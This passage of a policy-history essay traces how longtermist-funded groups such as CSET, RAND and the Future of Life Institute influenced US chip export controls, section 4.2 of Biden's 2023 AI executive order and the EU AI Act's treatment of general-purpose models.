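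Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's 2025 AI plan, told The Wire China that the real aim was economic and that the military rationale was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves." Because there were so many reasons to support the controls, they could probably have lost any one group of supporters and kept a majority in the administration, but they might not have survived without the people who did the work on them.

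### Whether to act, when and against what

The case for convergence is strongest on the decision to act at all, because some new restriction was likely in Biden's term whoever held the CSET alumni's jobs. Trump's measures, the commission's report and the mood in Congress all pointed toward further limits on Chinese chipmaking. According to The Wire China, the CSET alumni were told to start on equipment controls as early as the presidential transition, which suggests that someone more senior already wanted the controls.

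Both the group and outside events influenced the timing. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that Sullivan "gave us a lot of rope" at a time when Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine took up most of the White House's attention. Once Biden had approved the plan, officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy the H100, which Nvidia was about to mass-produce. Then Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, and China responded with missile tests and warships. A former official said the reaction created an "enabling environment" for the controls. Without Pelosi's trip, the rule might have come out weeks or months later.

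Without the CSET alumni, the White House would probably have waited longer to impose the controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and by early 2023 many officials had become interested in the chips AI runs on. If that interest would have led to the same rule, the alumni brought it forward by about a year. The difference could be larger, because by then Nvidia would have had more Chinese customers to lose and more reason to oppose the rule.

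A year's head start also achieved less than it might seem. Nvidia designed two new chips for China, the A800 and H800, which kept data-exchange speed below the limit but were otherwise very capable. It sold them legally until the administration banned them in October 2023. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, pointed out that China's imports of chipmaking equipment doubled after the controls began. Buchanan regrets the choice of technical limits and says the administration should have started with the 2023 measure, which accounts for processing power per unit of chip area.

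The White House wanted to restrict more items than Commerce did. Biden asked for a "surgical" policy, though on competition with China in general he told his team to "go for the jugular". In 2023 the Commerce Department, under Gina Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip roughly equal to the A800, and the White House and the Defense, Energy and State departments overruled it. Raimondo later called holding China back "a fool's errand". If the White House staff had been less determined, Commerce's narrower version might well have prevailed. But the other three departments usually favor tougher controls than Commerce does, and they didn't need CSET to persuade them.

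The group's influence is easiest to see in the choice to target computing power. Trump had restricted named companies, whereas the 2022 rule cut off all of China from chips above a set level of usefulness for training AI. Officials worried about missiles or surveillance could have blacklisted more laboratories and police suppliers, as their predecessors had. Doug O'Laughlin of the consultancy SemiAnalysis said one of the biggest surprises was that America would not sell China AI chips at all. His surprise is evidence that the idea was not common in Washington, because analysts who followed chips for a living would otherwise have expected it.

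Even so, the donors deserve only part of the credit or blame for that choice. Buchanan had been studying AI since about 2014, years before CSET opened, and Matheny already had a career in intelligence. Open Philanthropy's money gave them and Khan a place to work out the details of a very complicated supply chain, and brought them together with Chhabra before an election that put their party in power. Without CSET, the same team probably would not have arrived in 2021 with the same plan. McGuire's work at the commission shows that others were moving in the same direction, but they had got only as far as controls on equipment. CSET's funding probably explains much of why the government targeted AI chips as early as 2022, but little of why it restricted Chinese technology in the first place.

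### The controls since 2022

Officials have rewritten the controls several times, sometimes in opposite directions.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licenses for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Lower limit on processing power; A800 and H800 banned; 43 more countries covered | Tighter |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory and more foreign-made equipment covered; 140 companies blacklisted | Tighter |
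| January 2025 | Separate rule on AI chip sales worldwide | Tighter, but rescinded in May 2025 |
| 2025 | Nvidia's H20 chip restricted, then allowed | Tighter, then looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 chip | Looser |
| November 2026 | Limits on chips for overseas data centers; licenses for five more countries | Tighter |

Some accounts confuse the October 2022 controls on China with the AI diffusion rule of January 2025. Biden's officials wrote the later rule in their last days in office because they feared that China was getting chips through countries such as the United Arab Emirates. It set limits for most of the world, and Nvidia called it a "regulatory morass". Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025 but left the 2022 controls in force. The Washington Examiner describes Buchanan's role in restricting chip sales to China and then says that the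 Trump administration rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports", implying that his main achievement had been undone. Phenomenal World makes a similar mistake. The distinction matters for judging influence because the 2022 controls, the policy most closely tied to the CSET papers, stayed in force after Biden left office. The rescinded rule was a late extension of them that many of its critics thought went too far.

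The controls' survival under Trump is modest evidence of convergence. The CSET alumni had left government by January 2025, and Trump's staff had strong political reasons to undo their work, but they kept most of the controls and also restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's limits. Inertia could partly explain why the controls survived, since existing policies are hard to remove, but it does not explain the new restriction.

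Nvidia then got the H20 decision reversed. Its lobbyists had struggled for years with officials and Congress, and its representatives tended to dismiss opponents as uninformed. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, went directly to President Trump. In August 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and called the chip "obsolete". Two analysts told The Wire China that his language sounded distinctly like Nvidia's private talking points. Shared wording is better evidence of influence than a shared policy position, and here there was also a meeting, a motive and a reversal within months. Together, these show influence more clearly than anything in the public record about CSET.

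Trump's White House also had fewer people who could argue back. It had closed the National Security Council directorate that designed the controls, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had lost at least 30 percent of the staff who worked on export policy and licenses. Longtermist donors still funded research on export controls outside government. Good Ventures' *Institute for Security and Technology* (2025) records a grant of $240,597 that March to develop proposals for better enforcement and build support for them. That was less than a fifth of what Nvidia reported spending on lobbying in one quarter of 2026, and no grantee had Huang's access.

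After meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping, in 2025, Trump made a larger concession by saying he would allow sales of the H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, which Biden's officials had hurried to keep out of China. In January 2026, after months of lobbying by Huang, Commerce replaced its presumption of denial for the H200 with case-by-case review, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of the bureau pressed his staff to speed up approvals. By May the bureau had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

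Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to rely less on American technology, then withheld approval for large-scale imports. By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, and Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them to China.

The United States tightened the controls in November 2026, after a scandal. Huang resigned that month amid allegations of an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the United States is investigating for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China. Days later, the Commerce Department issued a new interim final rule. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as an attempt to stop companies from evading the controls through data centers in other countries. Safety groups had wanted action on diversion for years, and the rule has plenty in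 common with their reports, but the scandal better explains its timing.

Congress may go further than the administration wants. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported in July on a move to add three export control measures to the annual defense bill. On December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a slate of such bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that one of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would for at least 18 months bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation ahead of the H200. Jim Banks, the Indiana senator who once had a Horizon fellow on his staff, champions the bill. It also needed the support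 of Tim Scott and the leaders of both chambers, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said two weeks earlier that existing restrictions were enough.

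## The reporting rules in President Biden's 2023 AI order

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, allows a more exact test of influence than the chip controls, which outsiders know about mostly from the memories of people who worked on them. Forty-one days before the signing, Jeff Alstott of RAND gave a Senate subcommittee six written recommendations on AI and biosecurity, which anyone can compare with the order. RAND did contribute to the order, but Senator Ted Cruz was wrong when he later wrote to RAND that the order "captures all six".

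### What section 4 required

An executive order instructs federal agencies and can bind private companies only where an existing law allows it. The White House based its rules for AI developers on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Section 4.2 of the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so (Federal Register, 2023).

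According to AGORA's annotated copy of the order, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), that term covers only broadly trained models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and could seriously threaten security. The order's examples are models that help non-experts make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, automate cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception.

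Each company had to tell the government about its training plans and how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers. It had to report who held the model's weights (the finished parameters, which a thief could copy and run) and how it guarded them. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until the government's standards agency wrote guidance for such tests, companies had to report any they had run on biological weapons, hacking, influence over real or virtual events, and the possibility that a model could copy itself.

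Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, these duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their clusters' location and computing power. The order also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models.

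Section 4.2 did not require licenses, set a minimum safety standard or give the government power to block a model. A company could have reported that its model failed every test and still released it. Other parts of section 4 told agencies to write testing guidelines, protect critical infrastructure and reduce the risk that someone would order the DNA of a dangerous pathogen from a commercial supplier.

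### What RAND did

Politico's second investigation of the network, in December 2023, drew partly on a leaked recording of a meeting at RAND. According to Schreckinger, some employees worried that RAND had become a vehicle for putting effective altruism's ideas into policy after taking Open Philanthropy's money. Cruz's letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee published in September 2024, says Politico reported that Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts for the order and were particularly involved in section 4. VentureBeat similarly took Politico to mean that RAND researchers were key influences on the order's requirements.

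RAND has consistently described its part in more modest terms. In 2023 it said it had provided assistance and initial recommendations. In September 2025 it told Fox News, for the article *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that its researchers had supplied technical expertise and analysis "in response to requests from policymakers".

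These statements are compatible if Alstott's team did the work and Matheny stayed out of it. "Technical expertise" is also broad enough to include writing legal text, such as a paragraph that defines a computing cluster. RAND had strong reason to deny any involvement when Fox called, so its admission that researchers helped is credible. It is still unclear how much of the wording they wrote.

The phrase "in response to requests" matters more than the choice between "drafts" and "expertise". If the White House asked for help, somebody there already wanted rules on large models. That fits research on lobbying that finds outside groups mostly assist officials who share their aims. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, was probably sympathetic, since Matheny had brought him in from CSET. Alstott had worked at the National Security Council and the White House science office before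 he joined RAND. Officials who ask a former colleague for a number are asking for expertise, but their choice of whom to ask limits the answers they are likely to get.

Fox also quoted a 2017 talk in which Matheny told effective altruists that government jobs were "low-hanging fruit", that even fairly junior staff could have "incredible influence", and that people could also affect policy from outside government, through contractors and think tanks. The talk shows that he hoped for this kind of influence six years before the order, but it is poor evidence that he got it, since most people who go to work in Washington hope for the same thing. Fox's textual evidence is weaker still. As an example of effective altruist goals, Fox cited the order's statement that benefiting from AI "requires mitigating its substantial risks", but almost any government could say this about almost any technology.

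Cruz asked for records that would answer much of this. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* lists his requests, which included records of every meeting between RAND and federal employees from June 1 to November 1, 2023, and every document RAND had given the government since Biden took office. A dated RAND draft of section 4.2, compared with a White House draft from the week before, would be stronger evidence than all the public statements. The testimony is the best evidence available without those records.

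### The six recommendations and the text

In a footnote, Cruz supported the phrase "all six" by telling readers to compare the hearing with the order, but his letter does not go through the items. The first column of the table below summarizes the recommendations that Alstott (2023) gave the subcommittee on September 19 in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*.

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did | Result |
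|---|---|---|
| Clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips: report them, secure them, and check the identity of anyone running a very large computation | Required reports on clusters above a much higher threshold; set no security duty for clusters; planned identity checks for foreign cloud customers only | Reporting adopted; identity checks weakened; cluster security absent |
| Model security: developers of models above 10^26 operations must guard against theft and leaks | Required developers to report whatever protections they had | Weakened |
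| Independent assessment before and during training and before release, with unsafe models held back | Required developers to report test results | Weakened; power to hold a release absent |
| A safe harbor in which companies and government can share safety problems | Created no such protection for AI developers | Absent |
| Customer checks by sellers of gene synthesis services and machines | Planned a framework to "encourage" screening, including of customers; bound only federally funded buyers | Weakened |
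| Screening of synthesized genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | Used the same framework, with no length given | Weakened |

The order did not adopt any of the six in full. The letter's claim could be true only if "captures" means that the order mentions the same subject, and the order does not mention a safe harbor. The closest provision is a program in the health care section for recording clinical errors that involve AI, which had nothing to do with the companies Alstott was talking about.

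Split into their parts, Alstott's recommendations come to about ten measures: reports on clusters, security for clusters, identity checks on their users, security for models, a risk assessment before training, tests during and after it, a power to hold back a release, the safe harbor, and the two gene synthesis measures. The order adopted one, weakened five and left out four. Someone else might divide the list differently, but it would be hard to divide it so that the order adopted nearly all of them.

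The third recommendation shows most clearly how much the order left out. Alstott compared his proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches, which a company must pass before it can launch. The order included the tests but no reviewer, so developers could run the tests themselves and report the results to Commerce. A power to hold back a model would have burdened the leading companies more than anything else on Alstott's list, and it would have given the most support to the charge that RAND was writing a licensing system.

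This doesn't necessarily mean that RAND lost an argument, because its researchers may have advised on the reporting rules knowing that nothing stronger was legally possible. Alstott was addressing Congress, which can pass a licensing law, whereas Biden's staff had to work with existing laws. The Defense Production Act gave them a reasonable basis for demanding information but a much weaker one for forbidding a product. Even the reporting rules went too far for one lawmaker, who complained at a U.S. House hearing that Congress had never authorized the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies, and that the order used emergency powers to do it anyway.

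The two gene synthesis items are the weakest evidence of influence, because the government had been working on the problem for more than a decade. In 2010, the Department of Health and Human Services published guidance on screening both customers and sequences. In a revised version issued on October 13, 2023, two and a half weeks before the order, the department asked companies to begin screening sequences as short as 50 nucleotides by October 2026, so Alstott's figure of 50 matched the department's. The order directed the White House science office to build on existing government guidance. RAND and its funder also cared about biosecurity and may have helped get the subject into an order on AI, but they did not originate the policy.

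Cruz also wrote that the order let officials monitor "all companies" developing or even considering an AI model, but the definition and the threshold exclude nearly all of them. He described section 4 as a plan to control speech, but the tests in section 4.2 concern weapons, hacking, self-copying and influence over events, and only the last has much to do with speech. A separate part of the order dealt with labeling AI-generated images and text. Cruz could reasonably distrust what officials might do with that part, but Alstott had not asked for it.

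### Turning operations into chips

The order's 10^26 threshold was for the total number of operations (multiplications and additions) in a training run, however long the run took. People often confuse it with the order's threshold for computing clusters, which was a speed of 10^20 operations per second. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, for example, describes the 10^26 threshold as 100 septillion calculations each second, a speed that no computer has come near.

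Alstott counted clusters in chips, so comparing his threshold with the order's requires an assumption about how fast a chip is. Nvidia's H100, the best chip on sale in 2023, has a top speed of about 10^15 operations per second when it works with 16-bit numbers, a common choice for training. At that speed:

10^20 operations per second ÷ 10^15 operations per second per chip = 100,000 chips

That is ten times Alstott's threshold. The order did not specify a precision, and chips run faster on shorter numbers, so the answer varies.

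| Chip and number format | Operations per second per chip | Chips needed to reach 10^20 | Multiple of Alstott's 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, 16-bit | about 3 × 10^14 | about 320,000 | 32 |
| Nvidia H100, 16-bit | about 10^15 | about 100,000 | 10 |
| Nvidia H100, 8-bit | about 2 × 10^15 | about 50,000 | 5 |

On any of these assumptions, the order was far more lenient than Alstott's rule. His rule would have covered the cluster of 16,000 A100s that Meta finished in 2023, which had roughly a twentieth of the capacity at which the order required reporting. The first well-known site with 100,000 H100s, Elon Musk's in Memphis, did not start operating until 2024.

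The order's cluster threshold was also poorly matched to its model threshold. Chips in a real training run reach perhaps 40 percent of their top speed. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations, so Alstott's cluster threshold was about the smallest cluster on which a company could train one of his frontier models within a year. A cluster at the order's threshold would finish the same training run in about a month. A developer with 25,000 H100s could finish it in four months without owning a cluster large enough to report.

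The government would still have learned about that model, because its developer had to report it separately. But it lost an independent check on developers who didn't report, which is the main reason to cover hardware as well as models. If RAND's staff chose the cluster threshold, they wrote a rule that served their stated purpose poorly. More likely, someone else raised it, perhaps to spare ordinary data centers the paperwork.

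The model threshold was high too. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, guessed that very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single training run. A run of 10^26 operations costs roughly that much. It takes about 70 million hours of H100 time at 40 percent of top speed, or $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Clark's company, Anthropic, was one of those the rule was meant for, but this cost estimate doesn't rely on his account. Five weeks after the signing, Hammond (2023) testified to a House subcommittee, in *White House Policy on AI*, that no company had yet deployed a model that large and that none was likely to for a year or more.

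Hammond put the threshold at roughly 100 times the computing used for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Alstott had called it "several times larger" than any earlier system. Alstott was probably right, since outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold. The difference matters for judging who the rule was aimed at, because a threshold five times above the best existing model would cover the next generation of models, while one 100 times above it would apply only in the distant future.

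### Which came first

If RAND staff were sending drafts to the White House during the summer, Alstott may have been describing a text that already existed when he testified. Six weeks is a short time to add a new idea to a very long order that many agencies had to review. When the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies on July 21, 2023, it said it was already developing an executive order.

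Those commitments covered many of the same topics. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, to protect unreleased weights, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. The agreed tests included biological and chemical risks, hacking and whether a model could copy itself. Self-copying also appears in section 4.2 of the order but not in Alstott's six recommendations. The order's drafters evidently worked from the July list, or from the conversations with companies that led to it.

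The senators had also heard many of these ideas already. Before Alstott spoke, Mitt Romney told the Senate Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Spending Oversight that others had suggested a trial period in which experts test a new model before its release, an international agreement, a new federal agency, and tracking where powerful chips go. Romney had been attending briefings by people he called "luminaries" of the technology world. Some of the briefers may have had longtermist funding, but by September Alstott was not the only person proposing these ideas.

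An earlier hearing would have supported Cruz's case better. On April 19, 2023, more than six months before the order, Matheny testified before the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Matheny's written testimony recommended using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. Defense Daily covered the proposal at the time, which confirms the date. The testimony matches the legal basis and main subjects of section 4.2 more closely than anything Alstott said in September.

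| | Matheny, April 2023 | Alstott, September 2023 | Order, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Defense Production Act | None named | Defense Production Act |
| Clusters | More than 1,000 chips | More than 10,000 chips | About 100,000 chips (H100, 16-bit) |
| Training runs | More than 10^27 bit operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Model size | More than 100 billion parameters | None given | At least tens of billions of parameters |

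Matheny's figure for training runs, 10^27 bit operations, may be closer to the later figures than it appears. American export rules weight each operation by the bit length of the numbers involved, so one 16-bit operation counts as 16. If Matheny used the same convention, his figure equals about 6 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, or a little over 10^26 in 8-bit. If so, RAND proposed roughly the same limit in April as in September.

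RAND's proposed threshold for clusters, by contrast, rose tenfold between the two hearings, and the order set it about ten times higher still. RAND may have been adjusting its request to what officials or companies would accept, in which case they were influencing RAND too. The table does not support the view that the White House simply copied RAND's requests.

The choice of law is better evidence of RAND's influence than any of the numbers. The Defense Production Act is best known for its use with steel, ammunition and, during the pandemic, medical supplies. It isn't an obvious way to regulate software, so an official who had never talked to RAND would have been less likely to pick it. But the Biden administration had invoked the act often, even for baby formula, and Commerce had long used it to survey industries about their supply chains. Matheny and Alstott had both left the White House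 only in the previous year or so, and they might have brought the idea with them to RAND. The April testimony shows that RAND had the idea early, but not who thought of it.

The order also matched RAND's concerns in April about security at AI laboratories. Senator Mike Rounds had asked witnesses about an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Matheny, the head of RAND, thought a verifiable international pause was close to impossible, but said the strongest argument for one was that American laboratories needed time to improve their cybersecurity before adversaries stole their models. Much of section 4.2 concerns how companies protect their training runs and weights. Many officials shared this conventional national security worry, but it was also what Matheny had told senators worried him most about the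 laboratories.

### Where 10^26 came from

The 10^26 threshold is the only number that matches exactly, but it is weak evidence of who wrote the order's rules. Alstott attached it to a duty to keep models secure, while the order attached it to a duty to report. It is also a round number that other people had already used in public.

In July 2023, more than two months before Alstott testified, researchers led by Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI published a paper titled "Frontier AI Regulation". In an appendix, they considered how a law could define the models it covers. They wrote that the simplest way would be to include any foundation model trained with more than a set amount of computing, such as 10^26 operations. Several of the co-authors worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

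Companies had proposed the general approach even earlier, but without a specific threshold. Sam Altman told senators in May 2023 that the amount of computing was the easiest, though perhaps not the best, way to decide which models should need a license. That month Microsoft proposed requiring cloud providers to know the customers who use their most powerful machines, which resembles both Alstott's first recommendation and the order's rule on foreign customers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) notes that scholars and AI laboratories had supported compute thresholds in recent years.

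An official could have arrived at 10^26 without reading any of this. The July commitments applied to models more powerful than any then on the market. An official who wanted a power of ten that exempted current models and covered their successors would have had to choose 10^26. Training GPT-4 had taken an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations, so a limit of 10^25 would have covered a model already on sale, and 10^27 would have exempted the next generation or two.

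A rough calculation with invented figures illustrates how little the match proves about RAND. Suppose there was a 90 percent chance that the order would contain 10^26 if RAND chose the thresholds, and a 40 percent chance if officials took them from ideas in circulation. The match then multiplies the odds that RAND chose them by 2.25, which raises a starting probability of 50 percent to 69 percent. But the cluster threshold was about ten times higher than the one RAND had asked for. Suppose a gap of that size had a 30 percent chance of occurring if RAND chose the thresholds and a 75 percent chance otherwise. The gap then multiplies the odds by 0.4, which lowers the probability to 47 percent if the two pieces of evidence are independent.

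The July paper weakens the case against RAND but not the broader case against the network. The Centre for the Governance of AI also took money from Open Philanthropy, and it had spent years studying computing power as something governments could measure. If the drafters got their number from Anderljung and his colleagues, a longtermist-funded organization still supplied it. But employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind co-wrote the paper, so one could as easily call it an industry number. By the autumn of 2023, few people understood training runs well enough to suggest a threshold, and most of them worked for the companies or took longtermist money, so officials would have found it hard to get technical advice on the subject from anyone else.

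The funding's most important effect on this order may have been that a usable method, with specific numbers, was available when the White House wanted to regulate AI by measuring computing power. Donors had paid people to work out how a government could do this before any government wanted to. Without that method, officials might have defined the covered models by what they could do or named them individually, as the July commitments nearly did by referring to GPT-4 and its rivals. The reporting duty would probably still have existed, since the companies had already publicly agreed to much of what they would have to report.

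The computing threshold had critics from the start. Hammond supported it but said that dangerous abilities don't always depend on how much computing went into a model, so he approved of Commerce's power to revise the threshold. KSL's report found that people who had written such rules considered them an imperfect starting point. It also quoted the investor Ben Horowitz, who asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model of that size, though in that case Biden's order would have required the developer to send reports to Commerce.

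Hammond's support is some evidence of convergence. He was the senior economist at the right-of-center Foundation for American Innovation, and elsewhere in his testimony he complained about slow approvals and urged the government to adopt AI faster. Yet he thought the Defense Production Act rules were "warranted" for models that posed real risks to national security, and he considered attention to the risks of human-level AI fully justified. He asked Congress to keep the checks on foreign cloud customers from growing beyond their original purpose. His foundation has run training workshops with Horizon, so he had some connection to the network, but he did not share the Biden administration's politics.

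### The rest of the order

Pirate Wires, citing the Brookings Institution, calls Biden's first AI order the longest executive order ever written. Sections 4.2 and 4.4, which contain the reporting rules and the gene synthesis measures, make up about an eighth of it. Even if RAND had written both sections in full, about seven-eighths of the order would have come from elsewhere.

The order sets out eight principles, and only the first is about safety and security. The others cover innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and leadership abroad. In the civil rights principle, the administration promises to build on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a critic of the network, helped write. According to Hammond, most of the order was about promoting safe AI within government, through measures such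 as a chief AI officer in each agency, a council to coordinate them and a drive to hire specialists. He also welcomed its easier visas for foreign experts.

Buchanan described the order similarly a year later. In an interview for CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), he said that it ranged "from healthcare to hiring to housing" and included some national security, "but not a ton". He had reason to stress its breadth, since an administration that had promised to repeal it was weeks from taking office, but the order's text supports his description.

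The order is evidence against the fear that concern about extinction would push nearer problems off the agenda. It was the Biden White House's most important document on AI, and it gave far more space to discrimination, privacy and labor than to runaway models. A critic could reply that the parts on discrimination mostly asked agencies to issue guidance, while section 4.2 was among the few that put duties directly on companies, so the network's favored subject got the stronger legal tool. But those duties rested on the Defense Production Act, which is about national defense and would have been difficult to use against biased hiring software. There is also no sign that the drafters dropped a stronger civil rights clause to make room for the reporting rules.

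### What survived the revocation

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, ending the reporting duty after less than 15 months. Commerce had demanded its first reports from developers in early 2024, and that September it proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports and the same 10^26 threshold. It had not finished that rule, or the one on foreign cloud customers, when Biden left office, so the part of the order most closely connected with RAND never became a final regulation.

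Other parts of the order lasted longer. Buchanan said in December 2024 that agencies had completed all of the order's tasks on time. Revoking an order does not erase guidelines that an agency has published or dismiss the people it has hired. Trump's budget office kept the chief AI officers. In May 2025 Trump ordered a revision of the gene synthesis framework that Biden's order had produced, but kept its central rule that researchers with federal grants must buy from suppliers who screen their orders. The measures that survived best had the longest history outside the network or the least connection to it.

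The 10^26 figure also survived, because state legislators reused it in bills on frontier models. It may have started as an example in an appendix, and its reuse shows how a group can affect later laws by supplying a convenient definition, even when the rule that first used it is gone.

Buchanan predicted in the same interview that there would be more continuity than change under Trump, because the main ideas were "not particularly partisan". For more than a year he seemed to be wrong. In May 2026, Fortune reported that the administration, which had campaigned against Biden's approach, was about to reverse its position because of national security concerns. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes Executive Order 14409, which followed and directed agencies to work with companies on securing advanced AI and to assess how it could be used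 in cyberattacks. Trump's advisers had spent years attacking the people who advised Biden, so RAND is unlikely to have persuaded them to make the change.

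## The rules for general-purpose models in the EU AI Act

Unlike Biden's reporting rules, the European Union's AI Act is still in force. It puts heavier duties on many of the same companies, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that ignore them. But the Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, contained almost nothing about general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and include the ones behind ChatGPT.

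The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has the best claim of any longtermist-funded group to have changed this. Elon Musk backed it early on. Its other backers include Jaan Tallinn and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, according to NEWS.am's summary of a November 2022 Politico profile. Open Philanthropy therefore matters less here than it did in Washington.

European lawmaking is also better documented in public than White House policymaking. The Commission proposes a law, and the Council and the elected Parliament each write their own version. National governments meet in the Council, whose presidency rotates every six months. The Commission, Council and Parliament then settle the differences in closed negotiations called trilogues. Enough drafts are public to compare each one with what each group had asked for before it appeared.

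### An exemption and its reversal

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. Software for screening job applicants or assessing asylum claims was high-risk and had to meet strict requirements, while a spam filter had to meet almost none. A language model has no single intended purpose, so it fell outside the scheme. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) compared regulating such models under this law to fitting a square peg into a round hole. The gap was at least partly deliberate. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) cites Council minutes, obtained by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which show that the Commission thought a definition unnecessary "as only high-risk use is regulated".

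FLI opened its Brussels office in mid-2021 and answered the Commission's consultation that August. It wanted developers to assess all of a system's intended uses and any foreseeable misuse. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn co-founded, also responded. Their *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021) welcomed the proposal. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), the technology industry's trade association, took the opposite position from FLI, also in August. It said that a provider "cannot reasonably foresee all potential uses" and that more of the duties should fall on whoever used the system.

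The first official draft to cover general-purpose systems gave industry what it wanted. On November 29, 2021, the Slovenian presidency added an Article 52a, under which selling such a system "should not trigger any of the requirements" of the law (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2021). A company that gave the system a specific purpose would become responsible for it. The presidency worked from the written comments of 18 governments, so DIGITALEUROPE may have had little influence on the draft either.

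In March 2022 the Future of Life Institute proposed replacement articles in its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act*. These would have required developers of general-purpose systems to meet the law's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to meet its other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible". Developers would also have had to assess foreseeable misuse, keep looking for new risks, give instructions to their customers and register in a public database. An outside body would have checked each system before it went on sale.

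Two months later the French presidency reversed the Slovenian exemption. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) dates the text to May 13 and describes how it replaced Article 52a with Articles 4a to 4c. FLI had given its own articles the same numbers. Both definitions also refer to systems that perform "generally applicable functions" such as image and speech recognition.

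These matches are weaker evidence that France copied from FLI than they appear to be. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) shows that the phrase and FLI's list of examples had both appeared in the Slovenian draft, so FLI had borrowed its wording from the Council. FLI may have taken the numbering from the Council too. A second FLI paper, *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), mentions that France was reviewing comments from several governments and considering moving the article to 4a.

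France's proposal also differed in substance from FLI's. It covered only systems that might be used for high-risk purposes, applied only some of the high-risk requirements, and let developers check their own compliance. Even if FLI persuaded France to act, it did not persuade France to require outside inspections.

FLI wasn't the first to propose covering these systems. Its March paper credits Axel Voss, a German conservative in the Parliament, with an earlier version of the idea, and takes much of its reasoning from ALLAI, a Dutch group that works on responsible AI. But FLI had a draft ready when the French presidency was looking for one, and few other groups had worked out the details. The French delegation did not respond to Schyns's questions, so it remains unclear whether anyone there used FLI's draft.

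### Who else wanted the models covered

ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, six months after the French draft, so neither its release nor anything that followed can explain why the Council first brought general-purpose systems into the law.

Members of Parliament were also working on the question by then. In June 2022, the Greens and the Left proposed treating any system with indeterminate uses as high-risk, which in some respects went further than FLI's position. The center-right European People's Party wanted a limited check, the liberal Renew group wanted only rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the conservative ECR group wanted no rules. These positions follow the parties' usual views on regulating business, so FLI's three-person lobbying office is unlikely to be the reason the Greens favored regulation.

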